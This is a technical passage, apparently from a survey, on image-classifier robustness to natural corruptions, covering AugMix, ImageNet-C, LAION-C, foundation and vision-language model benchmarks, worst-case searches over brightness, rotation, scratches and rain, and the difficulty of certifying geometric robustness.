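where m is another random weight between 0 and 1. Blending keeps the picture recognisable. A long chain of operations on its own can quickly make it unrealistic.

The second half of the recipe is a penalty for inconsistency. The network computes label probabilities for the original picture and for two separate mixtures. If these three sets of probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, and their average is p̄, the penalty is

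⅓ [ KL(p₁, p̄) + KL(p₂, p̄) + KL(p₃, p̄) ],

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty is zero only if the network gives the same answer, with the same confidence, all three times.

For a fair test, Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix any operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, including contrast, brightness, noise and blur. AugMix lowered the average error of four network designs from 29.0% to 12.5% on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. On ImageNet-C, it lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7% to 65.3%, according to a copy of the benchmark's leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms, whose source was last updated in August 2022. The leading entry in that copy, with an mCE of 53.6%, combines AugMix with DeepAugment, a method that distorts a picture's internal representation in a neural network. Its error on clear pictures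 is 24.2%, slightly worse than that of the unmodified ResNet-50, so higher general accuracy cannot explain the gain.

Larger training sets also help. *The Many Faces* (Hendrycks, 2021) reports that ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C's four blurs was 65%, and that pretraining on a larger set of ImageNet images reduced it to 59%. AugMix, a data augmentation method, reduced it to 54%, and AugMix combined with DeepAugment reduced it to 45%.

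Training against the worst changes in an L-infinity ball instead raised the blur error to 74%. Such training usually lowers accuracy on clear pictures, which must explain part of the rise. The evidence on norm-ball methods is mixed, however. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried a different defence against small pixel changes, one that attackers had already broken. It reduced label changes by 41% on a smaller version of ImageNet-P.

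### When the test looks unlike the training

Excluding a benchmark's corruptions from training may not be enough to make the test fair. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one type of alteration at a time, overlaying several altered copies of each picture as AugMix does. None of the alterations was motion blur, but networks trained with geometric changes did much better under motion blur than an ordinary network, while those trained with colour changes did no better. This is probably because several slightly shifted copies of a picture look like motion blur when overlaid.

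To test this more widely, Mintun and colleagues needed a measure of how alike two alterations look. They ran pictures through a trained network and recorded how much each alteration changed the network's internal features on average. The distance between a training recipe and a corruption is then

min over a of ‖ f(a) − f̄_c ‖,

where f(a) is the average feature change for one alteration a drawn from the recipe, and f̄_c is the average for the corruption. The formula takes the minimum because a network needs only a few similar examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error under impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy pictures was almost zero.

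They compared this distance with the error rate for 512 recipes, one for every combination of nine basic operations. For twelve of the fifteen corruptions, the rank correlation was above 0.6, so recipes that came closer to a corruption generally had lower errors on it. Brightness was an exception, and for fog the distance did not predict the performance of AutoAugment, another widely used recipe. The explanation therefore works less well for some weather corruptions than for noise and blur.

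Mintun and colleagues wrote thirty new corruptions, including ripples, sparkles and checkerboards, and kept the ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would do about equally well on the new benchmark as on ImageNet-C.

| Training recipe | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C, in points | Gain on the new corruptions, in points |
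|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square part of each picture, lost almost all of its advantage, while the broader recipes kept more than half of theirs. Five networks whose robustness came mainly from something other than these recipes showed no consistent decline, so a harder test cannot explain the losses. One of the five, Facebook's ResNeXt-101, was first trained on a very large set of loosely labelled pictures. Its error was 38.1% on the old corruptions and 39.2% on the new ones.

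The objection limits what an ImageNet-C score can show, but augmentation can still be useful. An operator who knows that a camera will face fog can train the classifier on fog and make it more accurate in fog. The score is a weak guide to changes that nobody planned for, which Mintun and colleagues suggest might include glare for a self-driving car. They recommend that researchers develop a training recipe on one set of corruptions and test it on a second set that looks different. The results still depend heavily on which corruptions are in the second set. Without two of their ten new corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been practically no better than ordinary training.

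### LAION-C and the problem of familiar corruptions

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that training sets of hundreds of millions of web pictures already contain blur, noise, compression and bad weather. They searched LAION, a public collection of web pictures, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found pictures that looked like the benchmark's. On a standard measure of the distance between picture collections, LAION was about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from their new benchmark.

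That benchmark, LAION-C, has six deliberately artificial distortions, each at five levels:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of a grid with another small picture of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and squares.
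- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares of a 14 by 14 grid lighter and darker.

The test uses 4,368 ImageNet pictures in 16 broad categories such as "dog" and "boat", so random guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. Li and colleagues set the hardest levels so that either people or a mid-sized network would do no better than guessing. To check that the pictures still held enough information, they trained one large network on the distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 25% to 67% on stickers.

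Nineteen students took the same test in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The table gives average accuracy over all five levels. EVA-G, which performed best overall, is a very large image classifier, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are general-purpose models from 2024.

| Distortion | ResNet-50 | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average person | Best person |
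|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | 18.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | 20.8% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 7.0% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
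| All six | 19.9% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich called the best classifiers "decidedly subhuman" under corruption. By 2025, the best classifiers outperformed people on average, though people still did better on mosaics and glitches. On the luminance checkerboard, the corruption closest to a lighting problem, the classifier EVA-G was almost perfect while people struggled.

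The comparison needs care because each person saw only two of the six distortions. The "best person" in each row is therefore the best of about six people, and the overall 55.2% is not any one person's score. EVA-G had also trained on other ImageNet pictures. Some of its advantage may come from the background, since the stickers hide between 66% and 92% of the object but leave some of its surroundings visible. The classifiers and the students also tended to fail on different pictures. Most scores for the overlap in their mistakes were between 0.15 and 0.45, where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means mistakes on exactly the same pictures.

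It is also hard to tell whether a distortion is unfamiliar to a classifier or simply difficult. Li and colleagues count low accuracy as one sign that their distortions are new to the classifiers, but an object with 92% of its area covered by stickers would be hard to recognise even for a classifier that had often seen stickers. LAION-C contains no fog, snow or frost, and ImageNet-C's foggy pictures remain a fair, if crude, test for someone who needs a classifier that works in fog. For that purpose, having fog in the training pictures is an advantage. Prior exposure becomes a problem when people take the ImageNet-C score as evidence of how a classifier will handle unforeseen changes.

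### Foundation models in fog and frost

A vision foundation model turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other programs can use for many tasks. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six of them, from OpenAI's CLIP family and Meta's DINOv2 family. For classification, they used the largest DINOv2 model with one extra trained layer, and a CLIP model without further training. The CLIP model picks the label whose written name has the embedding most similar to the picture's. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under each change, averaged over the change's range of strengths. Food101 is a set of photographs of 101 dishes.

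| Change | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Fog | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Defocus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 6.8 |

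Liu and colleagues describe the models as generally not robust. That fits frost and blur much better than fog, which lowered DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet by only half a point. On Food101, frost was the most harmful change and lowered accuracy about three times as much as fog, a difference that a single "weather" score would have hidden. The losses are far smaller than the thirty-point drop that fog caused for ResNet-50 in 2019, but they are not directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues sampled five evenly spaced strengths of each change instead of using ImageNet-C's five levels.

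The paper's main contribution is a measure that needs no labels. It is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all altered versions of a picture. A radius of 0 means the alterations have no effect on the embedding, and 1 is the maximum. Classification accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, so an operator could use the radius to predict which pictures are at risk of being misclassified.

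The radius depends on the most extreme versions of a picture, so it is closer to worst-case accuracy than an average is. Liu and colleagues computed it from five versions per picture, so their estimate may be lower than the true radius for the whole range but cannot exceed it. In their trial with JPEG compression, the estimate rose as they added versions and levelled off at about five, but they did not show that five are enough for every kind of change.

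### Vision-language models and the order of severity

Benchmarks with numbered severity levels rest on the assumption that a higher level does more harm. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested this on eleven vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words. The models came from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. All have publicly available weights and at most 30 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger commercial models. The models answered multiple-choice questions, which is a broader task than classification but also depends on recognising what a picture shows.

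The benchmark has 42 image changes at three levels each, plus seven that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 settings. Saxena and colleagues ran them on two sets of questions, MMBench and MMMU-Pro. On MMBench, the nine models in the main comparison answered between 85% and 91% of questions correctly with clear pictures, and their accuracy fell by 46.7 points on average without any picture. MMMU-Pro is a much weaker test of vision, because removing the picture lowered accuracy by only 11.9 points.

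Most mild changes did little harm. On MMBench, 64% to 90% of the low-severity settings, depending on the model, lowered the score by a point or less. The serious losses came from a few changes that move pixels out of position. The worst were enlarging the image with poor interpolation and stretching it elastically, and the largest single loss was 34 points.

Glass blur, which swaps neighbouring pixels and smooths the result, was the clearest exception to the order of severity. Its lowest level reduced MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points across nine models, more than its middle level, which reduced them more than its highest. Darkening, which ImageNet-C leaves out, reduced scores by only 1.6 points at its strongest level. Saxena and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the models are sensitive to pixel shuffling because they process a picture as a grid of small patches. This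 would not by itself explain the reversed order, which may occur because stronger smoothing hides some of the disorder that the swapping creates.

The study also checked whether the loss grew from the low to the middle to the high level for every model and every change. It found frequent exceptions and only weak to moderate correlations between level and loss. This broader result is less secure than the one for glass blur because the check counts even the smallest reversal, and a single answer moves the score by about 0.1 points on the 869-question MMBench sample. Chance alone can easily produce the wrong order when a change lowers the score by less than a point at every level, but it can hardly produce a loss of 8.1 points, or about 70 questions per model.

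Saxena and colleagues included fog, frost, snow, rain and spatter, but their main results do not list these separately. Turning the picture upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, and only poor enlargement, elastic stretching and zoom blur, at their highest levels, lowered them more. Every kind of weather therefore lowered scores by no more than 10.3 points on average, even at its strongest. Noise affected the model families very differently, with strong shot noise lowering scores by 12.9 points for Gemma and 5.1 for the Qwen models.

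Testing only the strongest setting saves time but can mislead. DeepCert's truck in haze showed this for a single picture, and the glass blur result shows it for the average over hundreds of pictures and nine models.

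## Searching for the worst scratch, shadow or rain

ImageNet-C measures average accuracy. To estimate worst-case accuracy, researchers search for the scratch, light level or rain that makes a particular classifier fail on a particular picture. With g(x, a) for the changed picture and R for the allowed range of a, as before, worst-case accuracy is

P over x [ f(g(x, a)) = y for every a in R ],

so a single bad value of a is enough to lose the picture.

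A search usually tracks the margin, which is the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. A negative margin means an error. The search program picks a value of a, alters the picture, records the margin and picks another value, until the margin turns negative or the program runs out of tries. The simplest program picks every value at random. If a share p of the range causes errors, the chance that k random draws find at least one of them is

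1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each random draw has a probability p = 5% of causing an error on a picture, ten draws find at least one error 40% of the time and a hundred draws 99.4% of the time. If p = 0.1%, a hundred draws find one less than 10% of the time.

Random draws also sample the possible changes more sparsely as the number of parameters grows. A hundred evenly spaced values divide the range of one parameter into steps of about 1%. Spread evenly over two parameters, a hundred points allow only ten values for each, and over three, fewer than five.

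### Brightness alone, and brightness with contrast

In *TSS*, Li and colleagues ran such searches on an ordinary ResNet-50 that labelled 74.4% of 500 clear ImageNet pictures correctly. Brightness could shift by up to 0.4 in either direction on the 0-to-1 scale (written as ±40%). Their "random attack" draws 100 shifts for each picture and counts the picture as correct only if the label is right all 100 times, so it measures the worst case over 100 draws. Accuracy fell to 19.6% in the results table, though the paper gives 21.8% elsewhere. An adaptive search brought accuracy down to 18.4%. When contrast could also vary by ±40%, accuracy was 1.2% under the random attack and 0.0% under the adaptive search.

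The better of their two adaptive methods also draws values at random, but draws those near the ends of the range more often. The table shows the accuracy remaining after different numbers of draws.

| Draws per picture | Brightness, even draws | Brightness, draws near the ends | With contrast, even draws | With contrast, draws near the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 20.8% | 8.0% |
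| 20 | 26.6% | 19.8% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 18.4% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 19.6% | 18.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

At 100 draws, the two methods differ by only six pictures out of 500 in both settings. For brightness, this is because 100 values cover a single range well. They are about 0.008 apart on average, or two steps of 1/255, so a random search misses only failures confined to narrow bands of brightness. The failures also seem to lie mostly near the ends of the range, since ten draws that favour the ends do almost as well as fifty spread evenly across it.

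With contrast added, the methods agreed for a different reason: accuracy was already close to zero and could hardly fall further. At ten draws, their results still differed by almost 13 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, where more images were still classified correctly, accuracy was 21.0% after 100 draws spread evenly over the brightness and contrast ranges, and 9.6% after 100 draws near the ends of those ranges. Random and adaptive search therefore agree only when the draws are dense enough for the number of parameters, or when almost no correctly classified images remain.

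The TSS formula may explain part of the collapse, because it does not clip: a white pixel can reach 1.4, a value that never occurred in the network's training. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, multiplied pixel values by fixed factors and clipped the results. ResNet-50 labelled 85.8% of their unaltered pictures correctly, 82.8% at a factor of 0.6 and 82.2% at 1.4. Even if no picture failed at both factors, about 65% would be correct at both. Their pictures were probably easier than usual, because ResNet-50 normally scores about 76% on ImageNet. Multiplying by 1.4 also changes a dark picture much less than adding 0.4 does. Still, the 18.4% figure comes from one rather harsh definition of brightness and is a poor guide to how dusk affects camera images.

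### Rotation and shift, with three parameters

In an early study, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) showed how far worst-case accuracy can fall below the average. They rotated pictures by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size in each direction, trying all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. Under the worst combination for each picture, accuracy fell from 76% to 31% on ImageNet and from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10.

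They also tried the standard method for searching norm balls, which follows the slope of the classifier's error upward. It found far fewer failures than the grid because the error rises and falls many times across the range and the method gets stuck on small peaks. For pixel changes inside a norm ball, the peaks tend to be about equally high, so getting stuck matters less. A grid can also miss failures between its points, but *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that a finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly more.

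Training with random rotations and shifts helped little on ImageNet, where the network kept 34% accuracy against a grid search for the worst rotation and shift. Engstrom and colleagues then trained on the worst of ten random versions of each picture and took a vote among the network's predictions for several random versions of each test picture. Their best network reached 56%.

### Scratches drawn as curves

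A scratch needs more parameters than a rotation, because it has a position, a shape and a colour. Giulivi, Jere and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scratches*, draw each one as a Bézier curve, a smooth line defined by three points:

B(t) = (1 − t)²·P₀ + 2(1 − t)t·P₁ + t²·P₂, for t from 0 to 1.

The scratch starts at P₀, bends towards P₁ and ends at P₂. If it runs from (0, 0) to (100, 0) and P₁ is at (50, 80), its midpoint is (50, 40), halfway between the straight line and P₁. The three points take six numbers, and the red, green and blue parts of the colour take three more, so a scratch has nine parameters. Each part of the colour is either off or at full strength, which leaves eight colours, including black, white and pure red. The line is one pixel wide and hides the pixels under it.

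Giulivi and colleagues tested ResNet-50 classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and on TSRD, a collection of traffic-sign photographs with 58 kinds of sign. The sign classifier was 98% accurate. In more than 100 sign photographs, they marked the sign's surface by hand and allowed scratches only there. The search program could try up to 10,000 scratches or sets of scratches per picture. It used the classifier's scores but had no access to its internal workings. The table gives the share of correctly labelled pictures for which a search found an error, both for scratches and, for comparison, for other kinds of change.

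| Pictures | Change allowed | Error found |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Three scratches, 399 pixels in total | 97.9% |
| ImageNet | One square patch of 400 pixels | 79.5% |
| ImageNet | One scratch of 50 pixels | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Any 50 pixels, scattered freely | 83.9% |
| Traffic signs | Three scratches, 399 pixels in total | 100% |
| Traffic signs | One square patch of 400 pixels | 97.5% |

On ImageNet, the three scratches altered 332 pixels on average, or about 0.7% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture. Worst-case accuracy under such scratches is at most about 2% on these ImageNet pictures and zero on the signs.

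The choice of search program made a clear difference for three scratches, which have 27 parameters in total. With the same limit on tries, four programs found errors on 83.6%, 90.5%, 93.9% and 97.9% of the ImageNet pictures. Someone using only the weakest program would have concluded that 16% of the pictures might withstand every scratch, instead of 2%.

For many pictures, however, almost any search would work. On half of the signs, the program needed six tries or fewer. After so few tries, it has learned little, so its scratches are still close to random. If they were entirely random, a median of six tries would mean that roughly one set of scratches in nine changes the label of a typical sign. On ImageNet the median was 27, or about one set in forty. These conversions are rough, but they suggest that the classifiers have trouble with bold thin lines in general, not just carefully placed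 ones.

Real scratches on a sign usually show bare metal, primer or rust, so they are less colourful than the scratches in the unrestricted search. When Giulivi and colleagues limited the scratches to shades of grey, the search still found errors on 92.4% of the ImageNet pictures, and with colours taken from the picture itself, on 87.7%. The median number of tries rose from 27 to 94 with greys and 128 with the picture's own colours, so strong colours made errors easier to find but were not the main cause.

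Two simple filters corrected many of the errors. A median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle one of the nine values in the 3 by 3 square around it. A line one pixel wide usually fills only about three of those nine places, so the middle value comes from the background and the line disappears. This filter restored the correct label for 77.1% of the mislabelled pictures. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, restored at most 41.4%. Both lowered accuracy on undamaged pictures, from 76.7% to 73.0% with the median filter and to 74.4% with compression. The median filter works largely because the line is thin, since a scratch three pixels wide would fill most of the square. Giulivi and colleagues say that the filters may fail against extended versions of their scratches.

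They also acknowledge that they applied scratches to single views of each sign and did not vary pose, lighting or background, which limits the result considerably. The program drew each scratch into a finished photograph, where it stays sharp, evenly coloured and exactly one pixel wide. A scratch on a metal sign looks thinner as a car moves away, changes angle as the car passes and may shine or vanish depending on the sun. The experiment does not show whether the same scratch would cause an error each time a car approached the sign.

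Later work has made the damage look more natural. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on photographs of clean and damaged traffic signs to add cracks, rust, peeling paint and dirt to a clean sign. A short list of numbers controls the damage, and their search adjusts those numbers until the classifier gives a wrong label. They report that the resulting images mislead classifiers both digitally and in physical tests. Because the search selects damage that causes an error from everything the generator can produce, realistic appearance alone doesn't show how often weathering would produce the same pattern.

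### Rain and uneven light

Rain puts streaks in the air and changes the light. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched over both effects at once in *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*. Six parameters set the rain's brightness and density, the length and width of the streaks, and their direction and blur. The researchers model the light as a sum of soft round patches, each with its own position, strength and size, and multiply the picture by the resulting pattern.

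The search has two stages. The first keeps the rain pattern fixed and adjusts only how visible it is. The second changes the rain and the light together. It tries a small group of settings, keeps the most harmful ones and generates new ones near them. Automatic similarity measures penalise settings that change the picture too much.

Hu and colleagues tested their search on four CLIP-type models, using 300 everyday photographs in 30 categories, such as "umbrella" and "stop sign". They compared it with three earlier searches over natural light, shadows and artificial relighting.

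| Search | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clear pictures) | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Natural light | 94% | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Shadow | 84% | 82% | 95% | 79% |
| Relighting | 46% | 64% | 84% | 51% |
| Rain with light | 35% | 42% | 58% | 54% |

Rain combined with changes in light lowered accuracy by 39 to 62 points. The loss was 27 to 45 points without the changes in light and 12 to 20 points without the raindrops, so most of the harm came from the rain. The searches over shadow and natural light lowered accuracy much less, and EVA-CLIP lost only three points to the worst shadow.

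In Liu and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, which used randomly drawn fog, frost and blur, a CLIP model lost between 2 and 9 points on average. Losses under searched rain were much larger, but the search cannot account for all of the difference because the changes themselves are different. Hu and colleagues do not compare their results with random rain from the same ranges, a comparison that would separate the two effects. The first stage can also give the rain layer up to 70% of the weight when mixing it with the photograph. The similarity penalties discourage such extremes but cannot guarantee that a person could still name the object.

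The altered pictures also lowered the accuracy of models that the search had not used. When six vision-language models answered questions about the pictures, their accuracy fell by 27 to 33 points. However, all six use the image encoder of either OpenAI CLIP or EVA-CLIP, as do two of the classifiers, so the result is weak evidence about unrelated models.

### Some pictures are far more fragile than others

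An average does not show whether a few pictures fail often or many fail occasionally. In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) rotated and shifted each picture at random, within the same limits as Engstrom and colleagues, and recorded the share of its versions that a network labelled correctly. They call this share the neighbour accuracy. The network recognised every version of one bird photograph, giving it a score of 1. Another bird photograph, which the network also recognised when upright, scored 0.49. Across the CIFAR-10 test set, 42% of pictures scored below 0.75 and 20% below 0.50.

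One of their networks had the same design as the CIFAR-10 network of Engstrom and colleagues. It labelled 68.5% of random versions correctly, whereas the earlier network labelled only 3% of pictures correctly under the grid search. The two networks were trained separately, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Most pictures have at least one combination of angle and shift that causes an error, and the share of such combinations ranges from very small for some pictures to more than half for others.

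Whether a picture is fragile seems to depend largely on the picture itself rather than the network design. On CIFAR-10, 60% of pictures had a neighbour accuracy that differed by less than 0.2 between any two of the three network designs, and on two other datasets the share was 76% and 81%. However, the three networks learned from the same training pictures, so gaps in that training set may explain why they had trouble with the same pictures. Fragile pictures also tended to lie near the border between two categories in the network's internal features.

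A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to how well it handles altered versions of a picture. For one CIFAR-10 network, low confidence identified only about a quarter of the pictures with a neighbour accuracy below 0.75, while checking whether the predicted label changed across 15 random versions identified about 93%. This check works well partly because it is a smaller version of the neighbour accuracy measurement, but it doesn't need correct labels, so an operator could run it on a new picture.

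Weather produces a similar spread. Zhong and colleagues added random rain and fog to pictures from a driving simulator, without searching for the worst case, and tested networks that choose a steering angle. For one network, 45.8% of the pictures it handled correctly when clear had a neighbour accuracy below 0.75, meaning the angle was too far off in more than a quarter of the rainy and foggy versions.

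### When nobody arranges the weather

The angle of rain does not depend on a classifier's weaknesses, so an operator who wants to predict next winter's errors needs an average error rate, weighted by how often each kind of weather occurs. If the settings that cause errors make up only a billionth of the range, they add almost nothing to that average. A search that stops at the first error does not show whether such settings make up a billionth of the range or a tenth.

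The measurements by Zhong and colleagues answer part of this objection by showing that many of the bad settings are common. Some severe conditions also occur predictably. *Lost in Fog* (2026), which tests AI models that drive cars, scales brightness to 0.4 and 1.6 times its normal value to imitate the sudden changes at a tunnel entrance and in direct sun. A camera at a tunnel entrance is exposed to such changes every day, even if a benchmark's random draws rarely include them.

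Irshad and colleagues point out that wear on a sign builds up gradually and stays until someone repairs or replaces the sign, while a shadow or a laser beam soon disappears. If one sign in a thousand has a scratch that causes an error, the average accuracy over all signs barely changes, but cars with the same classifier may misread that sign again and again. How often they would do so depends on the changes in pose and light that Giulivi and colleagues left out.

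The argument for measuring worst-case accuracy is strongest when nobody knows how often each kind of weather occurs. For any mixture of weather within the range R, average accuracy is at least as high as worst-case accuracy, so a high worst-case accuracy would reassure an operator in any climate that stays within R. A worst-case accuracy of 3% wouldn't reassure the operator, but it wouldn't show that the classifier will do badly in ordinary use either. To rely on worst-case accuracy as a minimum, though, an operator needs a certificate instead of a search.

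## Why a guarantee is harder to prove here than for a norm ball

Testing every picture in a transformation set could prove robustness, but most of these sets contain infinitely many pictures, so a proof has to cover untested ones. Norm balls pose the same problem, and verifiers handle small balls fairly well. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless calls verification "intrinsically a much harder problem" for rotation and similar changes. Six arguments of varying strength support that view. Several apply to rotation but not to brightness, and some rule out only one kind of proof.

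### A ball around all the versions contains other classes

A norm ball that contains every transformed version of a picture can be too large to certify. For a slight brightening of an ImageNet picture, the L2 radius would have to be 38.8, about thirteen times the largest certified radius in the earlier comparison. Better methods cannot close this gap, because a ball that large also contains pictures with other correct labels.

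This is clearest with the L-infinity distance. Shifting a picture by one pixel can require a radius of 1, and a ball of that radius contains every possible picture. A classifier could be certified on that ball only if it gave every picture the same label. Even at radius 0.5, the ball around any picture contains a flat mid-grey image.

Mohapatra and colleagues measured how much the shortcut reduces the largest change of hue, saturation or lightness that can be certified. They compared three methods. The first calculated how far a given change could move the pixel values and used that distance as the radius in an ordinary norm-ball verifier. The second gave each pixel value its own radius. The third added the transformation as extra layers at the front of the network, so that the verifier worked with one parameter instead of 3,072 pixel values. The table shows the largest change each method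 could certify for a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, averaged over 200 pictures. Hue ranges from 0 to 6, and saturation and lightness range from 0 to 1.

| Change | One radius for all pixels | A radius for each pixel | Formula as extra layers | Formula, with the range split into parts | Grid search found an error at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Saturation | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
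| Lightness | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

For lightness, the ball certified less than a five-hundredth as much as the best method did on the same network, so it is a very poor way to enclose these sets. Giving each pixel its own radius helped a little, but most of the improvement came only when the verifier could use the formula. Each proof ruled out only one randomly chosen wrong label per picture. A full certificate would therefore give somewhat lower figures in every column except perhaps the last.

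### A box around a thin set adds pictures that never occur

A transformation with one parameter traces a line or curve through the space of all pictures. A box around that curve also has width in thousands of other directions, so almost all the pictures inside it are ones the transformation cannot produce.

Two pixels are enough to show the problem. Suppose their values are s and 1 − s, where s can be anything from 0 to 1, and the classifier is correct whenever the two values add up to more than 0.5. The sum is always

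s + (1 − s) = 1,

so the classifier is correct on every picture in the set. A verifier that uses a box keeps only the fact that each pixel lies between 0 and 1. Its box is the whole square from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At (0, 0) the sum is 0, so the proof fails, although no picture in the set has two black pixels.

The proof succeeds if the bounds depend on s. The verifier then adds s and 1 − s, the s terms cancel, and the sum is exactly 1. DeepG, a verifier for rotation and similar changes, uses bounds of this kind. Splitting the range of s also works, but each part needs its own proof. With k equal parts and a box around each, the lowest sum in any box is 1 − 1/k. Two parts give 0.5, which is just too little, and three give 0.67, which is enough.

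The set in this example is a straight line. Rotation produces a curve, which makes a guarantee harder to prove. The point halfway between two pictures is their average. For haze at a single distance, the average of a light and a dense version is a version of medium density, so it belongs to the set. But the average of a picture at 0° and the same picture at 30° looks like a double exposure, and it is not a rotation of the picture by any angle.

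Mohapatra and colleagues proved that if a verifier based on linear relaxation certifies a group of pictures in one run, the certificate also covers all their weighted averages. In their example, the average of two pictures of a 3 looks like an 8. A good classifier should label that average "8", so no single run can certify that it labels both original pictures "3".

Splitting the range helps here too, but rotation needs far more parts than colour does. Each pixel in the original image affects a given pixel in the rotated image only over a very small range of angles. Within that range its weight can rise from 0 to nearly 1 and fall again, and straight lines fit such a spike badly. Without splitting, Mohapatra and colleagues certified rotations of only 0.008° on average on a small CIFAR-10 network. They reached 10.65° by certifying half a degree at a time and dividing each half-degree into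 100 finer steps that shared one run. A grid search found the first errors at 30.81° on average, so a wide band of angles remained undecided.

### Two rotations of 15° do not make one of 30°

Interpolation loses information each time a program applies it. For example, shifting a row of five pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 to the right by half a pixel replaces each value with the average of two neighbouring values, which gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Another half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, whereas a single shift by one pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. A half-pixel shift to the right followed by one to the left gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0 instead of the original row. Rotation has the same problem, so two rotations of 15° differ from one of 30°.

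A camera in use delivers a disturbed picture x′, and the undisturbed picture x is unavailable. A norm-ball certificate can still cover x, because distance is symmetric. If x′ lies within distance r of x, then x lies within distance r of x′, so a certificate of radius r around x′ guarantees that the disturbance did not change the label. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) points out that this reasoning fails for rotation. Turning x′ back by the same angle does not restore x, so a proof that the label of x′ stays the same under every further rotation does not guarantee that x has that label. One of the paper's remedies is to compute a set that contains every picture that could have been rotated into x′, but this takes a lot of computation for each new picture.

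Other transformations compose without trouble. In Li and colleagues' brightness and contrast formula, e^k·(x + b), a change with parameters k₁ and b₁ followed by one with k₂ and b₂ equals a single change with

k = k₁ + k₂ and b = b₁ + b₂·e^(−k₁).

Whole-pixel shifts compose if pixels that leave one edge of the picture re-enter at the opposite edge, but not if the program fills the empty edge with black, because shifting back cannot recover the lost pixels.

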